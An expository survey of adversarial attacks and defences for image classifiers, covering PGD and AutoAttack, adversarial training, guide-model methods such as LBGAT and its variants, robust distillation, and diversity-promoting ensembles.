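# Transferability and adaptive attacks against adversarial defences that use guide models

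## Attacks, defences and the two roles of a second model

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In image classification, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet it can make a network label a photograph of a dog as a truck. Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in deep neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since proposed many defences, but other researchers soon broke most of them. Some defences use one or more additional networks. How much protection this gives depends on whether the extra networks are still in use during the attack and on what the attacker knows.

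*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example for an image x with true label y as a perturbed image x′ that is close to x but that the classifier gives a label other than y. The usual measure of closeness here is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker with a perturbation budget ε may change every pixel, but none by more than ε. ε is commonly 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is eight levels up or down for an image stored in whole numbers from 0 to 255.

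Real attackers need not follow such a rule. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the setting is highly limited, but they keep it because it is well defined and because a network that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

A few quantities come up in nearly every attack and defence. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, and these numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. In the example it is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is, so a high cross-entropy means a bad prediction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole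 distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical, and it is not symmetric. Between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.37 in one direction and 0.51 in the other.

### How an attack searches

Most attacks run the usual training procedure in reverse. Training holds the image still and adjusts the weights to lower the loss; the attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the image to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the update

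xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the loss, usually cross-entropy, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the pixels. α is the step size, and Π clips the result back into the budget around the original image.

As an example, an attack with budget ε = 0.031 and step size α = 0.007 has moved a two-pixel image from its original values of (0.500, 0.200) to (0.528, 0.190), where the gradient of the loss is (2.3, −0.4). The attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so it raises the first pixel by 0.007 and lowers the second by 0.007, giving (0.535, 0.183). The first pixel is now 0.035 from its original value, which is over budget, so clipping returns it to 0.531. The second is only 0.017 away and is left unchanged. At the new point, (0.531, 0.183), the loss has risen to a first approximation by 2.3 × 0.003 + 0.4 × 0.007, or about 0.01. The attack ignores the size of the gradient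 because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the best step to first order changes every pixel by the same amount.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs ended far apart but at very similar loss values, with no outliers.

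That was too optimistic about PGD in practice, partly because of the loss. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero. Computer arithmetic may then round it to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) compared seven objective functions for attacks and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst, which was cross-entropy. The best worked directly on the logits, and the Carlini–Wagner loss in common use today has the same form. It is the largest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, so it is negative while the classifier is right and turns positive when the label flips. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, it is −1. Carlini and Wagner used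 their objective to look for the smallest perturbation that works, but an attacker can also run PGD on it within a fixed budget.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning. The first is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far. The second runs the same search on a different loss, the Carlini–Wagner margin divided by a gap between logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. It targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, within a limit of 5,000 queries to the model. An image counts as robust only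 if all four attacks fail on it.

The attacks are varied because one can miss weaknesses that another finds. One model in Croce and Hein's survey was 81.30% accurate on clean images from CIFAR-10, the field's usual test bed, which consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. The cross-entropy attack lowered the model's accuracy only to 79.67%. The second attack, which uses the same kind of search with a different loss, lowered it to 41.16%.

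### Training against the attack

The best-established defence is to train on the attacker's output. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that most increases the loss for the current weights θ. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, the trainer runs perhaps ten steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the perturbed batch, which makes training considerably slower. PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, so the network learns to withstand whatever perturbations the training attack finds. Training with a weak attack can produce a network that looks robust only against weak attacks, so it matters how a defence builds its training perturbations.

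Robustness bought in this way costs some accuracy on clean images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: the images that the network gets wrong anyway, and the images that it gets right but that sit within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each:

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

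The first term trains the network to label the clean image x correctly. The second penalises differences between its outputs on x and on the perturbed image x′. Zhang and colleagues allow several choices for D, and *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the version that uses the KL divergence and maximises it with a few projected gradient steps. The search for x′ must start from x plus a little random noise, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

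The weight 1/λ in TRADES controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 49.14% to 56.61%, and clean accuracy fell from 88.64% to 84.92%. TRADES compares a network's output on adversarial inputs with the same network's output on clean inputs. The guide-model methods make a similar comparison but take the clean output from a second network.

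### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Those percentages are robust accuracies, meaning the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a particular attack, so each figure must be reported with the name of the attack.

If the network still gives the right label after PGD runs on a test image, the point where PGD stopped is harmless, but we learn very little about the other images within the budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and a budget of eight levels allows each value up to 17 settings, so there can be as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images around a single original. True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which none of these permitted images fools the network. Carlini and colleagues note that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable.

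A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check. When an attack fails, the test counts the input as robust, although an adversarial example may still exist. Measured robustness is therefore never lower than true robustness, and adding another attack to the test can only lower the measured figure or leave it unchanged. Carlini and Wagner make the general point that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and only a proof can give a lower bound. Proofs are much harder to obtain. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that defences with proofs could not yet compete with the measured robustness of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for large perturbations.

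Testing the same networks with AutoAttack lowered the bound on their robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. The best of AutoAttack's four attacks, used alone, left the Mądry network at 44.28%, slightly above the combined figure, because different attacks succeed on different images.

This complicates comparisons between defences. If one scores 57% and another 54% under the same attack, the first may be more robust, or the attack may work less well on it. The second explanation is a serious possibility when a defence changes the loss surface that the attack climbs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack can work, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

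### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a different network, the source model, and applies it unchanged to the target. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, but it is the weaker attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transfer attacks. A model can therefore do well against transferred perturbations and much worse against an attacker who has its weights. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, following the old principle from cryptography that only an easily replaceable key may stay secret.

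An attack is adaptive if someone designed it after the defence was fixed, with full knowledge of how the defence works. PGD at its default settings, run on the defended model's own weights, is a white-box attack but not an adaptive one. The same is true of AutoAttack, whose settings never change. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack.

An adaptive attacker reads the paper and the code and asks what might be stopping the standard attacks. One possible obstacle is gradient masking, where the defence's gradients don't point towards adversarial examples even though they exist. The attacker then chooses a loss and a search method to get round the obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues consider the choice of loss the key component and hold that nobody can automate the whole process. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the papers whose defences they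 tested.

### A guide in training, or several models at test time

In guide-target training, the guide model receives the clean image and the target model receives the perturbed one. The loss penalises differences between the two outputs and also trains the guide to classify clean images correctly. Both networks learn during training, whereas in ordinary distillation the teacher is already trained and stays fixed. *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (LBGAT; Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this method, as do *AdaGAT* and D2R. D2R also uses the guide's output to build the training perturbations.

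The defence uses the guide only during training. The LBGAT algorithm returns only the robust model, which is then deployed, so an attacker faces one ordinary network. PGD and AutoAttack run on it without modification, and classifying an image takes no more computation than with any other network of that size. Anything the guide contributed must be in the robust model's weights. The guide is useful to an attacker only as a possible source model, if a copy is available.

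An ensemble defence keeps all its models at test time and combines their predictions, for instance by averaging their probabilities. With two models and two classes, a perturbation computed on the first model might lower its probability for the true class to 0.3 but leave the second model's at 0.9. The average is then 0.6, so the ensemble still gives the right answer, and the attacker has to push the average below 0.5 to succeed.

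An attacker who has the weights can attack the whole ensemble at once. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so PGD can increase the ensemble's loss just as it would a single network's. If the models take a majority vote, the output changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so the attacker needs a smooth substitute such as the averaged probabilities. The defence works only if no permitted perturbation fools enough of the models at the same time.

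An ensemble needs perturbations not to transfer between its members. Guide-target training does not need this, but its training perturbations must be strong enough that the target also learns to resist attacks not used in training.

The names used in this literature do not follow the distinction. In "ensemble adversarial training", as Cui and colleagues describe it, a fixed set of models supplies perturbations for training, so the extra models act more like guides. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) proposes a "guided" attack that takes its guidance from the attacked model's own output on the clean image and uses no second network. AutoAttack is an ensemble of attacks rather than of models.

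Researchers who train with a guide model, including Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *D2R*, argue that it makes the target more robust than adversarial training with a single network, and that perturbations built from both networks improve robustness further. Supporters of ensembles argue that models which fail on different inputs can protect one another, because the others will still classify an input correctly when a perturbation fools one. Researchers who evaluate defences, chiefly Carlini, Tramèr, Athalye and their co-authors, argue that neither claim should be believed until somebody has seriously tried to break the particular defence with an attack designed for it, and failed.

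## The case for training a classifier with a guide model

The case for a guide model starts with the fact that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Cui and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, the large image classifier that most of this work uses as its target, on clean CIFAR-10 images, and it classified 95.80% of the clean test images correctly. After training with TRADES at its most robust setting, the same architecture classified 84.92% correctly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 78.76% to 56.50%. The robust CIFAR-100 network therefore misclassifies about 22 more of every 100 ordinary photographs, in exchange for partial protection against attacks that may never occur.

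Cui and colleagues think adversarial training damages what a network has learned about how classes relate. A network trained on clean images may give a dog a 50% chance of being a cat, which is a tolerable mistake because some dogs do look like cats. An adversarially trained network may label the dog a truck with high confidence. The clean network has good boundaries between classes but no robustness, so they propose using its boundaries to shape those of a second network trained on perturbed images.

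Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2020), in *Adversarial Concurrent Training*, arrived at a similar design through different reasoning. They suspected that the two goals in the TRADES loss, clean accuracy and stable outputs, conflict when one network has to meet both. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) gives this some support. It tested adversarial logit pairing, which penalises the squared distance between one network's logits on an image and on its perturbed copy. Robustness rose, but clean accuracy clearly fell.

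Arani and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each goal. A natural model trains on clean images and a robust model on perturbed ones. Each network's loss combines cross-entropy on the true label with a KL divergence that pulls its output towards the other network's. When they raised the weight of the KL term from 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the robust model's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 48.93% to 55.12%. At a weight of 1, the loss no longer uses the labels, and both networks scored 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

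With ResNet-18, a much smaller classifier, the robust model was more accurate than TRADES on clean images (84.33% against 83.49%) and under a 1,000-step PGD attack (53.62% against 52.12%). With a larger network, it was still more accurate on clean images but no longer more robust (50.44% against 50.63%). Arani and colleagues deploy only the robust model, as in LBGAT.

### Matching the guide's logits

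Cui and colleagues began with a fixed guide, in a method they call Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (BGAT). The trainer first trains the guide G on clean images and freezes it. The target T starts from random weights. For each training image x, PGD computes a perturbed copy x′ against the target, whose weights then change to reduce the mean squared error (MSE) between its logits on x′ and the guide's on x:

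MSE( T(x′), G(x) )

Suppose the guide's logits for a clean photograph of a dog are 5 for dog, 3 for cat and −2 for truck. The attack has pushed the target's logits on the perturbed copy to 2, 1 and 3, so the target labels it a truck. The squared gaps are 9, 4 and 25, with a mean of 12.7. Two thirds of the loss comes from the truck logit, so training corrects that logit most. Training also raises the cat logit from 1 towards 3, because the guide's output reflects that this dog looks somewhat like a cat.

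The target never trains on a clean image in this scheme, so it isn't obvious why its clean accuracy should benefit. Cui and colleagues argue that x′ is close to the worst point within the budget around x, so once training has converged, the target's loss is higher on x′ than on x. If the target learns to classify x′ correctly, it should therefore classify x correctly too. This argument is plausible for training images, but experiments are needed to test whether it holds for new ones.

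The frozen guide has the best boundaries for clean images, but a network that has to withstand perturbations may be unable to reproduce them. Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training (LBGAT) therefore trains both networks from the start, with the joint loss

MSE( T(x′), G(x) ) + β · CE( G(x), y )

where CE is cross-entropy, y is the true label and β is 1. The squared error now has a gradient for both networks. In the example, it pulls the target's truck logit down from 3 and the guide's up from −2, by equal amounts. The cross-entropy term keeps the guide accurate on clean images. Without it, the two networks could bring the squared error to zero by giving the same constant output for every image. The guide should end up with boundaries that still separate the classes but that the target can match more closely on perturbed images.

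Under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 27.46% with ordinary adversarial training, 30.20% with BGAT and 34.30% with LBGAT. Clean accuracy was 60.90%, 67.72% and 66.29%, respectively. BGAT's frozen guide did slightly better on clean images and LBGAT's learning guide did better under attack, as the argument predicts. The comparison is imperfect, though, because BGAT's guide was a pair of large networks and LBGAT's was a single ResNet-18. Liu and colleagues later made a fairer comparison for D2R, with a ResNet-18 as the guide in both cases, and the learning guide again gave the more robust target under PGD.

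### Why the target gets no cross-entropy term

In most adversarial training, the target's loss includes cross-entropy on the true label, but LBGAT leaves it out. The true label affects the target only through the guide's logits and the PGD attack that computes x′.

In the dog example, cross-entropy with the label "dog" treats cat and truck as equally wrong, so its gradient lowers the cat logit, while the squared error raises that logit towards the guide's value of 3. If the loss included both terms, the target would get conflicting corrections on the information that the guide is meant to supply.

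When Cui and colleagues added the term back on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD fell from 57.55% to 55.50%, while clean accuracy barely changed (88.22% without the term and 88.35% with it). Replacing the squared error with a KL divergence lowered robust accuracy to 56.10%. The KL divergence compares probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount, so it constrains the target less tightly than matching the logits does.

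They also tested whether the guide needs to be a separate network. In this test, the guide and target shared convolutional weights but kept separate normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 27.05% to 24.02%, and clean accuracy fell from 70.03% to 64.89%. This is consistent with the view that it is hard for one set of weights to serve as both guide and target.

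LBGAT's main results come from a version built on TRADES, with the weight on the TRADES penalty set to 0 or 6. With the weight at 0, the CIFAR-10 target model got 88.22% on clean images and 52.86% under AutoAttack, against 84.92% and 52.64% for TRADES alone. The CIFAR-100 target model got 70.03% and 27.05%, against 56.50% and 26.87%. The guide therefore raised clean accuracy by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 on CIFAR-100, at about the same robustness. With the weight at 6, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 29.34%, and clean accuracy, at 60.43%, was still almost four points above TRADES.

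I'd expect the extra training cost to be modest.

The guide is a small network that needs one forward and one backward pass per clean batch, while the target needs ten of each for the PGD attack alone.

### What clean training might supply

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, give a more mechanical explanation of why a clean network can be a useful guide. They use a simplified model of image data in which each class has two features, and either one is enough to identify it. For cars, these might be wheels and headlights. In their example, 60% of the images show both features, 20% show only the wheels and 20% show only the headlights. A network learns one feature first, say the wheels, and can then classify 80% of the images.

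Under clean training, learning the headlights as well lets the network classify the remaining 20% of images without reducing its accuracy on the others. Under adversarial training, an attacker can exploit the weights that detect a new feature, because they also respond slightly to unrelated patterns until further training removes those responses. Learning the headlights therefore helps with the 20% of images that show only headlights, but it gives the attacker a new way to attack the 60% that the network could already classify by their wheels.

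With Zhou and Pei's sample values, learning the second feature, headlights, raises the average error under attack by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training to reduce this error therefore leaves the feature unlearned, and the network fails on clean images that show only headlights. A guide trained on clean images has learned both features, so training the target to match the guide's outputs encourages it to learn both.

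The result depends on how exploitable the new feature is, which Zhou and Pei set at 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the feature already learned. If both are 0.3, error falls by 0.12 under the same formula, and adversarial training would learn the second feature without help. Zhou and Pei argue that the higher value is realistic early on, before training has cleaned up the new weights. The model shows how adversarial training could miss useful features, but its sample values are not measurements of a real network.

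### Changing the labels, the loss and the guide

A group at Newcastle University has since produced three variations on LBGAT. The earliest is DYNAT, which Liu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Label Adversarial Training for Deep Learning Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, designed to reduce robust overfitting. This is the tendency of robust accuracy on test images to peak partway through adversarial training and then decline. They blame the fixed labels and replace them with the guide's predictions:

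CE( G(x), y ) + β · CE( T(x′), ŷ )

Here ŷ is the class to which the guide gives the highest probability on the clean image. In the dog example, the guide's logits of 5, 3 and −2 reduce to the label "dog". Early in training the guide is often wrong, so the target learns from poor labels, which improve as the guide does. The guide learns only from clean images and true labels, and nothing in its training pulls it towards the target.

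DYNAT discards the information about similar classes that LBGAT was designed to pass on. The remedy for overfitting is also doubtful. A ResNet-18 can fit nearly all of the CIFAR-10 training set, so by the last epochs, when overfitting becomes a problem, the guide's labels should be almost identical to the true ones.

On its own, DYNAT reached 89.16% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 49.20% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.17% and 51.69% for ordinary adversarial training. Its headline result, 55.30% robust accuracy with 86.21% clean accuracy, came from combining it with a TRADES term, perturbations computed from the guide's labels, and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. AWP without DYNAT reached 53.90% robust accuracy. The dynamic labels seem to help mainly with clean accuracy, with most of the robustness coming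 from other parts of the training.

D2R goes back to matching the guide's full output and adds two terms to the LBGAT loss. Liu and colleagues argue that squared error captures the overall gap between two outputs but is less sensitive than the KL divergence to small changes in probability. The full loss is

λ · CE( G(x), y ) + MSE( G(x), T(x′) ) + α · KL( G(x) ‖ T(x′) ) + β · | KL( T(x) ‖ G(x) ) − KL( G(x) ‖ T(x) ) |

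The KL divergences compare the probabilities that the logits produce. The α term compares the same pair of outputs as the squared error. The β term is meant to make the two networks' predictions on the clean image more similar. It uses the target's output on that image, which LBGAT never uses.

The β term is an odd way to do that. It measures the difference between the two directions of the KL divergence, which can be zero when the networks disagree completely. If the guide's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the target's are (0.1, 0.9), the divergence is 1.76 in both directions and the term vanishes. Liu and colleagues report that the difference hovered around zero during training, and that its sign determined which network the term adjusted. Their tests on CIFAR-10 suggest that it contributes little:

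| α (KL term) | β (clean-output term) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88.35% | 52.80% |
| 1 | 0 | 88.14% | 51.69% |
| 20 | 1 | 86.48% | 53.52% |
| 30 | 1 | 85.87% | 53.87% |
| 30 | 20 | 86.00% | 54.04% |

Raising α from 0 to 30 increased robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by two and a half points. Raising β from 1 to 20 then added 0.17 points, or 17 of the 10,000 test images. With perturbations built from both networks, D2R reached its headline robust accuracy of 54.65%, with 85.68% clean accuracy. In the same comparison, TRADES had almost the same clean accuracy (85.72%) and 53.40% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. D2R therefore loses most of the clean accuracy that LBGAT had gained, but is 1.25 points more robust than TRADES.

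### Holding the guide back

The third variation changes how the guide learns. In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared LBGAT with a version in which the squared error no longer adjusted the guide. The guide became more accurate on clean images, but the target became less robust. The researchers inferred that a somewhat less accurate guide works better, and aimed to increase the target's influence on the guide.

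AdaGAT trains the target on the same squared error as LBGAT. The guide's loss has an additional term:

CE( G(x), y ) + MSE( T(x′), G(x) ) + λ · MSE( stop[T(x′)], G(x) )

The stop-gradient operation, written here as stop[·], treats the target's output as a constant, so the extra term moves only the guide, bringing it closer to the target. When λ is 2.5, the squared-error gradient on the guide's logits is 3.5 times what it would be in LBGAT.

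A second version takes the square root of the extra term, because squared error has a weak gradient when two outputs are already close. If every logit differs by 0.1, taking the square root makes the gradient five times as large. This version reached 53.87% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.23% for LBGAT in the same tests.

The rationale for the less accurate guide is that clean images are much easier to learn than perturbed ones, so an unconstrained guide improves quickly and its outputs become too difficult for the target to match. A guide that stays closer to the target's current outputs gives the target a goal it can approach. Zhou and Pei make a compatible argument. They divide the benefit of clean training into correct guidance and reduced difficulty, and argue that a method has to balance the two.

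Liu and colleagues warn that if λ is too large, the guide becomes nearly a copy of the target and adds nothing useful. In their tests of the squared-error version, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.50% with λ at 1, 53.71% at 2, 53.59% at 2.5 and 53.49% at 3. They chose 2.5, which performed best against the other attacks.

DYNAT and BGAT also fit the pattern, since neither lets the target influence the guide and both favour clean accuracy over robustness. But none of these experiments shows that the guide's low accuracy causes the benefit. The extra term lowers the guide's accuracy and also brings its outputs closer to the target's, and the second effect could explain the whole benefit. Testing a guide made less accurate in some other way, such as by training it on fewer images, would help to separate the two effects. AdaGAT's results tables give only robust accuracies, so its effect on clean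 accuracy is also unclear.

### Two robust networks as peers

In all of these methods, one network specialises in clean images. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) instead trained two robust networks together in Collaborative Adversarial Training (*CAT*), after noticing that networks with similar robust accuracy fail on different images. A network trained with ordinary adversarial training and one trained with TRADES gave different predictions on 22.54% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

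Each CAT network keeps its own training method and computes its own perturbed images. It then passes these images to its peer and learns to match the peer's output on them. This matching term has 95% of the weight in the loss, and the network's original loss has the other 5%. As with Arani's two networks, training collapses without any labels.

The better of two WideResNet-34-10 networks trained with CAT reached 86.51% accuracy on clean images and 54.20% under AutoAttack. CAT also reduced robust overfitting. Under ordinary adversarial training, a ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 47.55% at its best checkpoint to 41.57% at the end, compared with a fall from 51.02% to 49.31% under CAT.

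Two networks trained with the same method also improved each other, but by less, which supports the idea that differences between the networks matter. Each network predicts alone at test time, so CAT is not an ensemble defence, although ensemble defences also start from the observation that networks can fail on different inputs.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

Like guide-target training, adversarial distillation trains one network on another's outputs, but it is meant to help small networks, which gain less from adversarial training than large ones. The teacher is a large robust network that stays fixed, and the student is a small one intended for cheaper hardware. In LBGAT and its successors, the guide is usually the smaller network and has little robustness to pass on, so the target's robustness has to come from its own training on perturbed images. When Arani and colleagues attacked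 their natural model, it kept only about 11% accuracy even after training alongside the robust one.

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several distillation methods using the same teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 that scored 54.33% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 reached 48.04% with ordinary adversarial training and 50.01% with ARD, an early distillation method. It reached 51.49% with RSLAD, which replaces the true labels with the robust teacher's probabilities, and 52.02% with AdaAD, which looks for perturbed images on which teacher and student disagree most.

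The paper's own method, CGARD, searches within the perturbation budget around each training image for one image that is adversarial for the student and another on which the teacher is at least as confident in the true class as it is on the original. The student, given the adversarial image, learns to match the teacher's outputs on both. CGARD reached 52.46%, which closes about 70% of the gap between ordinary adversarial training and the teacher.

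The two traditions differ on whether clean outputs make good labels. Zhou and Pei point out that ARD and RSLAD avoid the predictions of clean-trained networks as harmful to adversarial training, while LBGAT depends on them. The conflict is smaller than it looks if the guide is also learning, because the target then influences the guide's outputs. But BGAT used a frozen guide trained only on clean examples and still improved on ordinary adversarial training in both clean and robust accuracy, so clean outputs can't always be harmful.

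A more robust teacher is also not always a better one. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists a network with 63.38% accuracy under AutoAttack as a bad teacher and one with 56.94% as a good teacher. This resembles AdaGAT's finding about guides, since a teacher's or guide's own score is a poor measure of how much it helps the network that learns from it.

Some recent methods combine the two approaches by using a frozen clean network alongside other sources of robustness. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) trains a student from two fixed teachers, a clean one for clean images and a robust one for perturbed images. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses a frozen clean model where the training images have no labels. The clean model's predictions replace the missing labels when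 the attack computes its perturbations, and its outputs on clean images keep the robust model accurate. Ordinary adversarial training needs labels, so it would not be possible in this setting without the guide's predictions.

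## The case for ensembles whose members fail on different inputs

Guide-target training still depends on adversarial training, so its robustness comes with lower clean accuracy, even when the guide reduces the loss. Supporters of ensembles hope to avoid most of that loss. Each member can remain an ordinary, accurate network that an attacker could easily fool on its own, as long as the same perturbation doesn't fool the others.

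Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, draw on a conjecture by Ilyas and colleagues to argue that ensemble members could fail on different inputs. The conjecture is that networks are vulnerable because they rely on non-robust features. These are patterns in image datasets that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person, and a small perturbation can change them. Adversarial training pushes a network to do without these features, which lowers its accuracy. Because non-robust features are plentiful, different members of an ensemble could rely on different ones.

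The case is strongest when the attacker doesn't have the model's weights, as is common for deployed systems, and must rely on a transfer attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) points out that to fool the ensemble, a transferred perturbation must exploit a weakness that several members share.

Networks share weaknesses unless something makes them fail on different inputs. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. With a budget of 8/255, about 90% of the PGD perturbations that fooled one also fooled another. Yang and colleagues attacked ordinary ensembles with perturbations computed on other ordinary ensembles. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 0% whether the ensemble had three, five or eight members.

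*Regularized Ensembles and Transferability in Adversarial Learning* (Chen and Vorobeychik, 2018) was an early attempt to make ensemble members differ. It varied the penalties on the size of the members' weights, and few perturbations transferred between members. But the results it presents come from DeepFool, an attack that stops at the smallest perturbation that works. Ravikumar and colleagues found that only 5.5% of DeepFool's perturbations transferred even between their near-identical ResNet-18s, so a low transfer rate under DeepFool is weak evidence that two networks differ.

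### ADP: different second choices

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains an ensemble's members to differ in how they divide probability among the incorrect classes. Suppose two members both give a photograph of a dog a 0.7 probability of being a dog. If both put the other 0.3 on "cat", a perturbation that makes the image more cat-like may fool both. If one puts it on "cat" and the other on "truck", the same perturbation is less likely to fool both.

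To measure diversity, ADP takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and scales them into a vector of length one. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix M, the diversity is det(MᵀM), the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members this is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when both favour "cat" and 1 when one favours "cat" and the other "truck". Training minimises the members' cross-entropy losses minus the quantity

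α · H(F) + β · log det(MᵀM)

where H(F) is the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. Pang and colleagues prove that the diversity term has no effect on the ideal solution without the entropy term, because the members would simply put all their probability on the true class. With both terms, three members and ten classes, the ideal solution gives each member its own three of the nine wrong classes.

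Pang and colleagues attacked an ensemble of three very small networks (ResNet-20) with ten steps of white-box PGD. ADP raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under this attack from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. With five members, accuracy rose from 37.4% to 44.2% at 0.01. On clean images, each of the three ADP members made slightly more errors than the members of an ordinary ensemble, but the ADP ensemble as a whole made slightly fewer (6.56% against 6.78%). Training with ADP took only about 10% longer.

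Budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 are a third and two thirds of the usual one, and a ten-step attack is weak. When Yang and colleagues retrained ADP with three members and attacked it with 50 steps from five random starts, accuracy was 9.3% at 0.01 and 0.4% at 0.02. They also noticed that, at 0.02, an eight-member version had higher accuracy against white-box PGD (4.9%) than against transferred perturbations (0.4%). An attacker with the weights could have used the transferred perturbations too, so the higher white-box figure suggests gradient masking. ADP diversifies the members' outputs on clean images, but that diversity may not carry over to perturbed ones.

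### GAL: gradients that point apart

Kariyappa and Qureshi work on the response to perturbations more directly. If the gradients of two members' losses point the same way, a perturbation that harms one probably harms the other. The gradient alignment loss (GAL) penalises this:

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(∇ₓLₐ, ∇ₓL_b) ), summed over all pairs of members a and b

The cosine is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth approximation of the maximum, so the penalty falls mainly on the most closely aligned pair. The training loss is the average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL. The members also need a modified activation function, because the usual one sets many entries of the gradient to zero, which leaves the penalty with little effect.

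Only two members can have fully opposite gradients. With five, the best possible arrangement gives every pair a cosine of −0.25, so the separation possible across all pairs shrinks as the ensemble grows.

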